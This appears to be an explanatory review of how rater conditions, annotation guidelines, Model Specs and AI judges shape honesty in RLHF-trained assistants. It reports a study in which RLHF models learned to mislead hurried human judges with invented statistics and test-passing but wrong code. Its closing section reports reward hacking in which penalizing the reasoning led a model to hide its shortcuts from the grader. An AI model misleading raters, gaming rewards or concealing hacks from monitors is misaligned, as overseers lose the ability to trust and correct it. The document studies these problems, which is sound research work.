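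Psychiatrists did much worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three of them used the same rubric to rate 360 AI answers to invented mental health messages. Their reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm.

In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent account of their approach. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third emphasised culture. Averaging their scores could therefore reward an answer that none of them would have given. The company could specify one approach in its guidelines, but it would then be choosing the policy and using the psychiatrists to apply it.

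### Experts can be swayed too

Experts may know more than crowd workers and still be influenced by presentation. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered medical questions with 82.6% accuracy when they had an AI's help and 70.8% without it. When the AI's advice was wrong, they resisted it 92% of the time if it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. The physicians were using the advice, not rating it, and the answers with citations may have differed in other ways. Still, a rater with a medical degree could plausibly make the same mistake.

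Knowing who wrote an answer can also affect how experts rate it. In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them lower than doctors' answers, while physicians who didn't know rated the two about equally. The physicians who set the accuracy labels for the main experiment seem to have been among those who knew, so some answers labeled "low-accuracy" may have been better than that.

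It is less clear that experts' judgments should take precedence on tone. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts and a group of crowd workers judge 200 conversations in which someone offered support to a person with a problem. The experts agreed with one another fairly well, with a median kappa of 0.58. Agreement between experts and crowd workers was 0.33 in the paper's results section, though its discussion section gives 0.20.

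The crowd workers were more generous than the experts on 18 of 21 measures. In one part of the data, the experts considered some replies dismissive. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowd worker thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. Giving some of the crowd workers an hour of training didn't close the gap.

But on six of nine measures, the people who had asked for support gave ratings closer to the crowd workers' (median kappa 0.33) than to the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that both groups may have inflated their scores out of politeness. If the ratings were sincere, a company that relied on experts for tone would train its assistant to comfort people in ways they don't find comforting. In Coyne's terms, experts are a good source of evidence about facts but aren't necessarily representative of users.

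### Hiring specialists

Companies have been recruiting more educated raters for several years. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes "super raters" at GlobalLogic, who usually have a master's degree or doctorate. They earned $20 an hour or more, while generalists doing the same kind of work started at $16. Ricardo Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade, became one of the first 25 super raters in May 2023. In 2024, the Christian Science Monitor reported on an assistant professor of anthropology who had gone into AI work. Dozens of contracting firms were recruiting people for Gemini at the time.

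Raters with higher degrees may not know the subject of the question they are rating. GlobalLogic had employed super raters for about a year and a half when Google told contractors to stop skipping specialist prompts. A former teacher may be excellent at spotting a confusing explanation but no better than anyone else at checking the dose of a heart drug. Matching raters to subjects takes more organisation than raising the entry requirements, but it makes a skip rule more useful because skipped tasks can go to someone who knows the subject.

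Fraizer reported on pay and a union campaign, not on whether super raters made Gemini more honest. Comparing Gemini before and after they began work wouldn't show that either, since Google changed many other things over the same period. To find out, Google would have to train one copy of the model on specialists' labels and another on generalists', then compare the two models' false claims.

Freitag and colleagues estimated that ranking Chinese-to-English systems reliably would take 3,720 professional ratings per system, compared with 951 for English-to-German, so costs can rise quickly on harder material. A company can save money by having generalists rate first and a specialist review their work, much as Handshake AI does for OpenAI. This works only if the generalists' mistakes reach the specialist, and generalists who don't realise they are wrong won't flag anything.

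### Which kinds of dishonesty can experts catch?

Experts should help most in catching false claims in their own field, especially ones that a quick search can't settle. They should also help catch some omissions, and flattery that depends on a factual mistake, such as agreeing that the flu jab causes flu. An accountant would probably notice that a café's budget leaves out rent, even if every sentence in the assistant's reply were true.

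Subject knowledge helps raters much less when the flattery concerns taste or effort. A cardiologist has no special ability to tell whether "What a thoughtful question!" is sincere or excessive. The experts in the empathy study were stricter than the crowd, but their expertise was in communication. For this kind of flattery, a clear definition with examples may help more than subject expertise.

Omitted doubt is even harder to detect. An expert can tell whether the evidence on a treatment is uncertain, and the HealthBench figures suggest that physicians often agree about this. But the expert can't see how sure the model was. A physicist who knows that water boils at around 70 °C on the summit of Everest may find "Probably around 70 °C" needlessly timid and prefer "70 °C", even if the model was only guessing. Whenever a guess happens to be right, rewarding the plainer answer would teach the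 model to leave out its doubt. The method in *MetaFaith*, which has raters look at several answers to the same question, avoids this problem and needs no expertise in physics.

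## What do pay, deadlines and monitoring do to ratings?

An expert can catch a false claim only if they have time to check it. A physicist with three minutes to rate the Everest answers may pick the one that sounds right, as a novice would. Pay, deadlines and the threat of dismissal could therefore matter as much as a rater's knowledge or the wording of the guideline.

### Reported conditions

Alba reported that the contractors who rated Google's Bard in 2023 earned as little as $14 an hour and had deadlines as short as three minutes. They described minimal training and heavier workloads. In May of that year, Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the staffing firm Appen, wrote to Congress that the required speed could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". Stackhouse also said that an automated system flagged raters who took too long. Google disputed this and said that Appen handled all performance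 reviews.

Appen dismissed six of these contractors in June 2023, soon after emailing them offers of bonuses for longer hours. They complained to the US labour board that Appen had fired them for organising, and Appen reinstated them before the end of the month. Google said that its suppliers set pay, hours and tasks. If so, Google decides how thoroughly raters should check an answer without controlling how much work its suppliers give them.

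Gemini's raters made similar complaints two years later. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarises a Guardian report in which raters described tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines. One said she felt pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. These raters worked for GlobalLogic at $16 to $21 an hour. Google again replied that ratings don't directly affect its models.

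GlobalLogic also expected its content moderators to be 97% accurate while forbidding them to ask each other too many questions, according to Fraizer. This limit could make any guideline less effective, since raters often learn how a rule applies to a hard case by asking a colleague. In February 2025, GlobalLogic barred staff from using its social channels during working hours, two weeks after union members had used them to circulate a survey on pay and conditions. The same month, it dismissed Ricardo Levario, who had helped distribute the survey. Levario told Fortune (2025) that workers who push for better conditions are "intimidated or fired".

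More than 200 contractors on Google's AI products said they lost their jobs without warning in August 2025. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025), which draws on a report in Wired, adds that "super raters" hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 an hour, while those GlobalLogic hired directly earned $28 to $32. Some workers saw the dismissals as an attempt to silence protests. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions. Many of these accounts come from people in dispute with their employer, and none of the reports measured whether the ratings got worse.

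According to the latest reports, some of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs in 2026 for using AI to do their rating. One dismissed contractor said they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work, without using detection software or revealing what made them suspicious. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. The staffing firm Mercor said its contracts prohibit using AI this way and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

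Another contractor admitted to Cox that they chose answers at random or picked the worst one on purpose. The contractor wasn't sure this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

### The price of a careful check

Raters under these conditions may have a reason to hurry, even though most probably aren't trying to sabotage anything. Suppose a company pays 70 cents for each comparison. A rater who spends three minutes on each one completes 20 an hour and earns $14. A rater who follows the guideline better, by looking up the facts in both answers, spends nine minutes on each one, completes fewer than seven an hour and earns $4.67, a third as much.

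This example assumes that the company pays per item, but the reports about Google's raters give hourly wages. Speed targets have a similar effect on hourly staff. If the target is 20 items an hour, a rater who spends nine minutes on one item has about two minutes and 40 seconds for each of the others. A rater who spends nine minutes on every item still gets the full hourly wage, but reaches only a third of the target and may soon lose the job.

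Pay per item also discourages raters from reading the guideline. A rater who spends twenty minutes reading a new version loses the pay for about seven comparisons, and this happens again each time the company changes the rules.

The same pressure can affect the example answers that companies use for supervised fine-tuning. Accenture's workers on the Bard project had to submit as many creative responses as possible each day, according to Alba. Rushing may do little harm when the task is a poem about dragons, but a writer who had to submit as many factual answers as possible would have little reason to check them.

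### Three minutes and a bonus for accuracy

Higher pay might not solve the problem if the deadline stays the same. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a bonus for correct judgments and tested how often AI models fooled them.

In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could see the passage, a model's choice and its argument for that choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which is too long to read at a normal speed in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests.

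The readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one. At one judgment every three minutes, that comes to $30 to $60 an hour, at least twice the lowest hourly rate for work on Bard.

Wen and colleagues had people judge the output of small models before and after RLHF, under a time limit. The training rewards came from sources other than these raters. For the reading task, one reward model imitated judges from an earlier study who had no time limit, and another learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. For programming, the reward imitated a hurried check. People in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

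| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF | All judgments that were wrong, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judges | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After RLHF, people approved the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the models were barely more accurate. In one of the reading experiments, people did worse than chance.

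Readers used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the version trained with RLHF, so the raters weren't being lazy. The RLHF version was better at making wrong answers look right. It invented convincing statistics and quotations for the reading task, and for the programming task it wrote code that was hard to follow but could pass every test a rater tried.

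The programming bonus also encouraged raters to overstate their confidence. A fully confident verdict earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, while saying "unsure" earned $2. A rater with no idea could therefore expect to earn $5 by claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from choosing "unsure", and they warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities. A similar bonus could easily lead raters to hide their doubts, even at a company that wants its assistant to admit uncertainty.

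In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the original study's code and argue that major bugs may explain much of the effect attributed to RLHF. During training on the reading task, the model saw only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, so it often lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model saw none of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in the Chatbot Arena version, they found no evidence for the original claim, and the model became more accurate as its reward rose. However, they fixed only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human ratings.

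The increases in the table are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The "before" figures are less affected by this problem, because they measure how well people caught mistakes the model made before RLHF. Well-paid readers with three minutes accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers, and programmers with ten minutes accepted about 30%. If raters miss 41% of mistakes, a 3-point penalty meant to stop a model from answering when it is less than 75% confident will stop it only when it is less than 58% confident.

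The bugs also resemble an exaggerated version of a real problem. A reward model that isn't given the passage can only score an argument on how it sounds, and a rater who has no time to read the passage has the same limitation.

Wen and colleagues had no untimed comparison group, so we can't tell from their experiment how many of the mistakes the deadline caused. A better test would be to give raters the same guideline and answers but different deadlines, then train a separate assistant on each set of labels.

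### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Careless ratings do more damage when the mistakes point in the same direction. Suppose careful raters choose the correct Everest answer 60% of the time, and half of them stop being careful.

| What the careless half does | Labels favouring the correct answer | Its final share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (everyone is still careful) | 60% | 98% |
| Chooses at random | 55% | 88% |
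| Picks the surer-sounding wrong answer 70% of the time | 45% | 12% |

Random choices weaken the raters' preference but can't reverse it on average, so with enough labels the correct answer is still chosen more often. When raters share a bias, extra labels only make the company more confident in the wrong result.

Cox's contractor matches this description fairly well, and was probably right to doubt having much effect alone. A rater who chooses at random adds nothing on average, while one who chooses the worse answer cancels out one careful rater. If one rater in a hundred chose the worse answer, the 60% in the example would fall to 59.8%.

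Random choices can still skew results when there are too few labels for them to cancel out. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) took 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, treated them as correct, and replaced some of them with random ones to see where three of the 64 models would then rank on the leaderboard.

| Model | Original rank | With 5% random votes | With 10% random votes |
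|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 36 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 41 | 34 |

With 10% random votes, Mistral went from three places ahead of the larger Llama model to seven places behind it. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons, so each had relatively few votes, and a tiny difference in score can move a model several places in a ranking. The study doesn't show that 10% of visitors vote at random, and Zhao and colleagues say they can't estimate the true share. It also doesn't show that a model trained on such votes would become less honest.

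Deliberately biased votes did more damage. When 10% of the votes went to a chosen model regardless of quality, each of the three models climbed at least four places. Zhao and colleagues also submitted 100 automated votes to the live site, and its bot checks didn't stop them. All 100 were ties, to avoid distorting the data.

Deadlines probably cause more shared mistakes than random ones, because people in a hurry tend to use the same shortcuts. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the most assertive answers, which actually contained the most errors. Contractors who secretly use the same chatbot could also make the same mistakes.

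### A hypothesis about strain

Stress could be another source of shared bias. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that raters under sustained psychological strain start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They present no data from raters to test this hypothesis. The evidence they cite on strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material. It isn't known how often people who compare assistant answers work under similar conditions.

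Even a small effect of strain on raters could matter. If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53:47 in its favor. With β = 0.1, the trained assistant would then give the comforting answer 77% of the time. It might be less candid as a result, since a comforting answer can easily leave out bad news.

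Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. For raters in equal groups, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the formula

effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of raters, n is the size of each group that works under the same conditions, and ρ is the correlation between judgments within a group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, the labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average bias, but it makes the bias harder to measure. Nobody has measured ρ for RLHF raters, so 0.1 is only an illustration.

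Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose five tests. If they are right:

- Raters' preference for validating answers should grow as they see more distressing content.
- Trained assistants should be unusually validating in response to trauma or loneliness, but not to neutral questions.
- Assistants trained by different workforces under different conditions should differ most on prompts about trauma.
- Affected assistants should spend more of an answer on validation before they redirect the user, for example towards advice.
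- When a prompt is on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal, affected assistants should lean towards support.

Only the first test involves observing raters directly, and outsiders can't run it because it requires a company's private records. Positive results on the other four could have a simpler explanation, such as a company deliberately making its assistant warm. If raters' preferences stayed steady over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model and rubric, that would count against the hypothesis.

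### Hidden test questions

A company can catch careless raters by mixing in test questions whose answers it knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a rater who receives basic pay plus a bonus for doing well enough on such questions. They conclude that a good test question has a highly certain answer and looks like an ordinary task. In an experiment on the recruitment platform Prolific, these questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people which option to choose.

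The number of test questions strongly affects who earns a bonus. Suppose that, on average, a careful rater gets 90% of them right, a rater who is careful half the time gets 70%, and a rater who chooses at random gets 50%. The company pays the bonus to anyone who scores at least 80%.

| Rater | Chance of a bonus with 10 test questions | Chance of a bonus with 40 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 93% | 98% |
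| Careful half the time | 38% | 11% |
| Chooses at random | 5% | Less than 0.1% |

Ten questions are enough to catch most raters who choose at random. But they often miss raters who are careful half the time, and 7% of careful raters don't get the bonus. Forty questions work much better, but at three minutes each they take two hours of paid work that produces no new labels.

Test questions are also least useful where honesty guidelines are hardest to apply. A company can write one about the boiling point of water on Everest, but it is hard to be sure whether an assistant has expressed too much doubt. The answer key also acts as a guideline. If it favours the wrong answer "85 °C" for being direct, raters who want the bonus have a reason to reward confident mistakes, even if the written guideline puts truth first.

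### Checking raters against experts, themselves and each other

The standard alternative is to have an expert check a sample of ratings. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that this works poorly for preference labels, because a conscientious rater can have different preferences from the expert. They propose checking whether raters are consistent with their own earlier choices, because someone who chooses at random often won't be.

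They also compare two kinds of bonus, using as a benchmark an ideal company that can see exactly how careful each rater is. Checking four times as many items cuts the gap between the real company and the ideal one by slightly more than half with a pass-or-fail bonus, and by about three-quarters with a bonus that rises steadily with measured quality. This favours the steadily rising bonus when a company can check a lot of work, although the result comes from a mathematical model in which raters weigh their pay against their effort.

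In the same model, a careless rater flips a coin. This leaves out the more worrying kind of carelessness, in which raters all favour the surer-sounding answer. A rater who always does that is perfectly consistent and could earn the full bonus, while a conscientious rater with no settled view may look careless.

Some companies might prefer to pay raters for agreeing with one another, because this requires neither experts nor an answer key. But raters can then earn less for being correct when most of their colleagues are wrong. Suppose 60% of raters choose the confident wrong answer about Everest, and each rater earns a bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague. A rater who looks up the boiling point and chooses the correct answer gets the bonus 40% of the time. Choosing the wrong answer would raise that to 60% and save several minutes. GlobalLogic's 97% accuracy target could have a similar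 effect if it measures accuracy by agreement, which Fraizer's report doesn't specify.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measures of agreement, recommends treating agreement as a context-dependent sign of reliability rather than an absolute measure of quality. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed computer science students unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. Their kappa was at most about 0.27 on every quality they rated, so a company that dismissed raters for disagreeing this much would have dismissed all four, even though they were conscientious.

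Zhao and colleagues suggest asking raters to explain their choices, which could make them think harder and help a company spot careless work. But explanations take time to write, so if the deadline doesn't change, raters have less time to check facts and more reason to have a chatbot write the explanations.

Longer deadlines are the most direct remedy for rushed ratings, but they are expensive. At $14 an hour, a nine-minute comparison costs $2.10, while a three-minute one costs 70 cents, so the same budget buys a third as many labels. The careful labels could still be better value. If raters choose the correct answer 55% of the time when they rush and 60% when they take care, one careful label is as informative as about four quick ones. If haste makes raters choose the wrong answer more often than the right one, collecting more quick labels won't correct the error.

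## Do guidelines still matter when AI models do the rating?

A company that can't afford careful human ratings can have an AI model score answers instead. This model judge has no hourly target or bonus, and it can have the guideline in its prompt every time it scores an answer. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model never receives the guideline, so a rule matters only if human raters act on it.

### From a written rule to a reward

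Anthropic introduced the best-known version of this idea, Constitutional AI, in 2022. It wrote a short list of principles, which it called a constitution, and used them at two stages of training. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model answered a harmful request, criticised its own answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model read a request, two answers and a randomly chosen principle, and picked the answer that fitted the principle better. Anthropic trained a reward model on these preference labels, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

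In that project, the judge rated harmlessness, while human raters still rated helpfulness. The judge's labels were probabilities instead of single votes. When it reasoned step by step before choosing, those probabilities tended to be close to 0% or 100%, so Anthropic limited them to between 40% and 60%. Even a label within that range can have a large effect, as the 60:40 split did in the Everest example.

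A company can also give the judge a rubric and use the total score as the reward, without training a separate reward model.

OpenAI went further in 2024 with deliberative alignment, a method that trains the assistant on the text of the policy itself. A model is given a request with the relevant policy in its prompt, and it reasons about the policy before answering. A judge that also has the policy picks the best attempts. OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on those attempts with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model learns to recall the policy and apply it.

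These methods all still require discretion when principles conflict. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that training algorithms have to settle such conflicts just as annotators do.

### One rubric item, from wording to score

Suppose a company writes a rubric for questions like the one about Everest. It gives 5 points for a correct figure, 3 for answering the question, and 2 for an item that reads "Admits uncertainty". The judge checks each item, and the reward is the total divided by 10.

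| Answer | Correct (5) | Answers the question (3) | Admits uncertainty (2) | Total | Total with 4 points off for a false figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "70 °C" | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| "Probably around 70 °C" | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "Probably around 85 °C" | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| "85 °C" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

Without the deduction, a confident wrong answer scores one point higher than "I don't know", even though the rubric rewards admitting uncertainty. If the model starts out giving those two answers equally often, then after reinforcement learning with β = 0.1 it gives the wrong one 73% of the time. With the deduction, that falls to 5%. The reward for admitting uncertainty is the same in both cases, so its effect depends on the rest of the scoring.

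The last column nearly matches the order in OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025, which is, from best to worst, a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The only difference is that the rubric ranks the hedged right answer above the confident one. The company could fix this by giving a correct answer the last 2 points only if it isn't hedged. But an assistant has to decide whether to hedge before anyone has checked its answer, so this change would reward lucky guesses.

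The judge also needs the correct boiling point. If it makes the same mistake as the assistant and has no answer key, it gives 8 points to "85 °C".

OpenAI uses a system of this kind to test its models, but has not said that it uses it to train them. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), it released 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses of the Spec, each with a short rubric. GPT-5 Thinking uses the Spec, the conversation and the rubric to score each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7. The answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7. For example, an answer with scores of 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 passes, but it would fail if one of the 6s were a 5.

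Guo and Wolfe found that giving the judge rubrics made its scoring more accurate, even though it already had the Spec, which in theory should have been enough. To check each rubric, they had people label invented answers as compliant or not and compared the judge's verdicts with those labels. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the judge. Comparing its verdicts with human labels should reveal a rubric that the judge misreads, but might not reveal a mild preference for answers in its own style.

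### How the Model Spec changed

OpenAI published the first draft of the Model Spec in May 2024 and described it as guidance for researchers and data labelers who create data for RLHF. It based parts of the draft on documents it already used for RLHF, so the public Spec was partly related to its annotation guidelines from the start. One default was "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which sounds much like Google's Project Mint rule against preachiness. OpenAI included an example that made the meaning clearer than a definition would. In it, the assistant tells a user who believes in a flat Earth that scientists disagree, and stops arguing when the user insists.

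The second version, from February 2025, made the default style "warm, empathetic, and helpful", according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. By March 2026 the intended reader had changed too. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the primary audience as people, including OpenAI's staff, users and policymakers, rather than the model.

The 29 October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) paraphrases the new version of honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain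 about. OpenAI also dropped most of its rules on style. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Reuters, says OpenAI's current models don't fully follow the new version yet.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach anyone what to do in hard cases. That could matter because human raters tend to fall back on their own opinions when a rule is short, and a model judge with only easy examples also has to decide hard cases on some basis the text doesn't supply.

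### OpenAI and Anthropic on honesty

Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026. It relies more on character and judgement than on rules, and Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's latest revision has, if anything, widened the contrast between the two companies' approaches. The companies want much the same honesty in ordinary conversations, and differ mainly in who can switch it off.

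| Question | OpenAI, Model Spec (October 2025) | Anthropic, constitution (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| May the assistant tell white lies? | Not by default | No |
| May a developer have it hide which model it is? | Yes, and it may claim not to know | It may decline to say, but not deny being Claude |
| Should it volunteer information? | Yes, if deliberately leaving it out would materially change the user's understanding | Usually, but other considerations can outweigh this |
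| When should it express doubt? | When doing so would or should affect what the user does | Its stated confidence should match the evidence |
| Should it disagree with the user? | Yes, respectfully | Yes, tactfully but without being vague to avoid controversy |

In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know which model it uses. When a user asks, the approved reply is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." Anthropic would let Claude keep the secret but would count pretending not to know as deception.

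OpenAI gave its rules different levels of authority. Only an explicit instruction could override the defaults against lying and sycophancy, but context alone could override the default on expressing uncertainty. A user who asks for quick one-line answers might therefore get fewer caveats about uncertainty, even without asking to leave them out.

Both companies try to separate tone from substance. When a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will forgive them, OpenAI wants the assistant to be sympathetic without promising that she will. Anthropic gives the example of a user whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time.

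These documents also deal with the café's business plan better than the published rater guidelines do. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, an assistant would be lying by omission if it noticed the missing rent and kept quiet, but not if it never noticed. The 2026 revision adds that GPT should consider how the user might respond to "overlooked consequences", a phrase that fits the missing rent.

### Do the private instructions match?

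OpenAI says that the Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions but is "fully consistent" with how the company wants its models to behave. It also describes much of the writing as translation, in which staff simplify existing work on behaviour and safety. More detailed internal documents therefore exist, and OpenAI itself is the source of the assurance that they agree with the Spec. Anthropic also uses more specific guidelines in training, and its constitution has final authority over them.

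Leaked documents allow a partial check of rater instructions against public policy. Both the Project Lily documents and the Spec call for warmth without sycophancy. But the Spec also puts honesty first when it conflicts with warmth, ruling out even polite white lies, while the leaked definition of an excellent answer has no rule for that conflict. A rater who had only that definition would be applying guidance that is consistent with the public policy but less complete.

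Consistency is also a weak promise where the public text is vague, because quite different private rules could all be consistent with it. The announcement leaves unclear whether OpenAI removed the style guidance only from the Spec or also stopped using it internally. If its raters and model judges still use detailed rules on tone, the removal only means that outsiders can read fewer of them. If OpenAI has dropped those rules internally as well, its models have more freedom.

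OpenAI has published its evaluation rubrics, which is more than most developers offer. The rubrics show how it tests finished models, but its training priorities could be different, as with InstructGPT.

### How much do specifications leave open?

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for gaps by generating requests that pit one value against another (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, 2025). They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in each pair. They also generated versions in which the user leaned towards one side. After filtering, they had more than 410,000 requests.

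One user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph saying that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve IT costs, with no caveats. OpenAI's default against misleading people covers third parties such as the board, but the user's explicit instruction can override it. An assistant could write the paragraph, refuse, or write it and separately warn the user that the figure needs support.

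Zhang and colleagues put the requests to 12 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value on a scale from 0 to 6. Most of the models differed substantially on more than 70,000 requests in a varied subset of 300,000. The researchers then gave three model judges the full Model Spec and asked whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. An answer failed if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

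| 1,000 requests drawn from | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Those that split the 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Those that split OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The first column of results is partly to be expected, since five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one. The second column is more informative, because if the Spec were clear, five different answers should usually include at least one that complies. Yet as the answers diverged, it became more common for all five to fail. In a finer comparison, all five failed on 0.7% of the requests with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most.

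When Zhang and colleagues read such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other or had more than one reasonable meaning. But all five models could also fail together because OpenAI's training taught them the same bad habit, even if the Spec is clear. The requests were designed to cause conflict, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users run into such conflicts.

AI judges can interpret the same guidelines differently. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given the same Spec, but each pair agreed only about 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the Spec's principles. InstructGPT's human raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time on a different task, so replacing people with models hasn't obviously made guidelines less open to interpretation.

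### Can a model use guidelines written for people?

Model judges respond to detailed instructions, at least on tasks with a right answer. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) gave three models guidelines that experts had written for human annotators. The models had to mark diseases, chemicals and other biomedical terms in research abstracts. Each test used 100 abstracts that people had already annotated.

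The table gives F1 scores without and with the guidelines. F1 combines the share of a model's marks that are correct with the share of the correct marks that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 0.46 → 0.73 | 0.40 → 0.63 | 0.31 → 0.55 |
| BC5CDR | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| BioRED | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.61 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.53 |

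The guidelines helped every model on every dataset. The gains were largest on NCBI Disease, which has its own scheme for dividing disease names into types such as a specific disease or a class of diseases. GPT-5's training presumably covered what a disease is but not how these annotators separated the types. Guidelines may help with "honest" for a similar reason, since a capable AI judge can apply the word's usual meaning but can't infer from it whether a particular company counts a missing warning as dishonest.

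Kim and colleagues also had the models revise the guidelines after studying their own mistakes on ten abstracts. The revisions usually raised the models' scores by only 0.01 to 0.03. GPT-5 kept missing conditions that appeared in lists of symptoms. A new rule cut those misses from seven to one in the ten abstracts, but the revisions also caused some false marks. Companies that revise a rule on hedging will probably see similar side effects.

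Smaller models followed the guidelines unreliably in pilot tests, so a company that uses a cheaper model as a judge may lose some of the benefit of careful wording. The study also had expert annotations to compare against. Candour often has no such reference answers, so a judge could follow a guideline faithfully without anyone being able to tell whether the guideline was right.

### When a penalty teaches silence

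When a machine applies a rule to many responses, a flaw in the rule can affect many of them. Google found an example when it studied training that acts on a model's written reasoning, the text the model produces before its answer. The problem was reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. A model penalized for discussing its shortcuts can avoid the penalty by not mentioning them.

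Google measured the effect in a small, non-production training run in which the grader could see the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Hacking-related terms became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run that hid the reasoning from the grader, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning made the model mention them less often.

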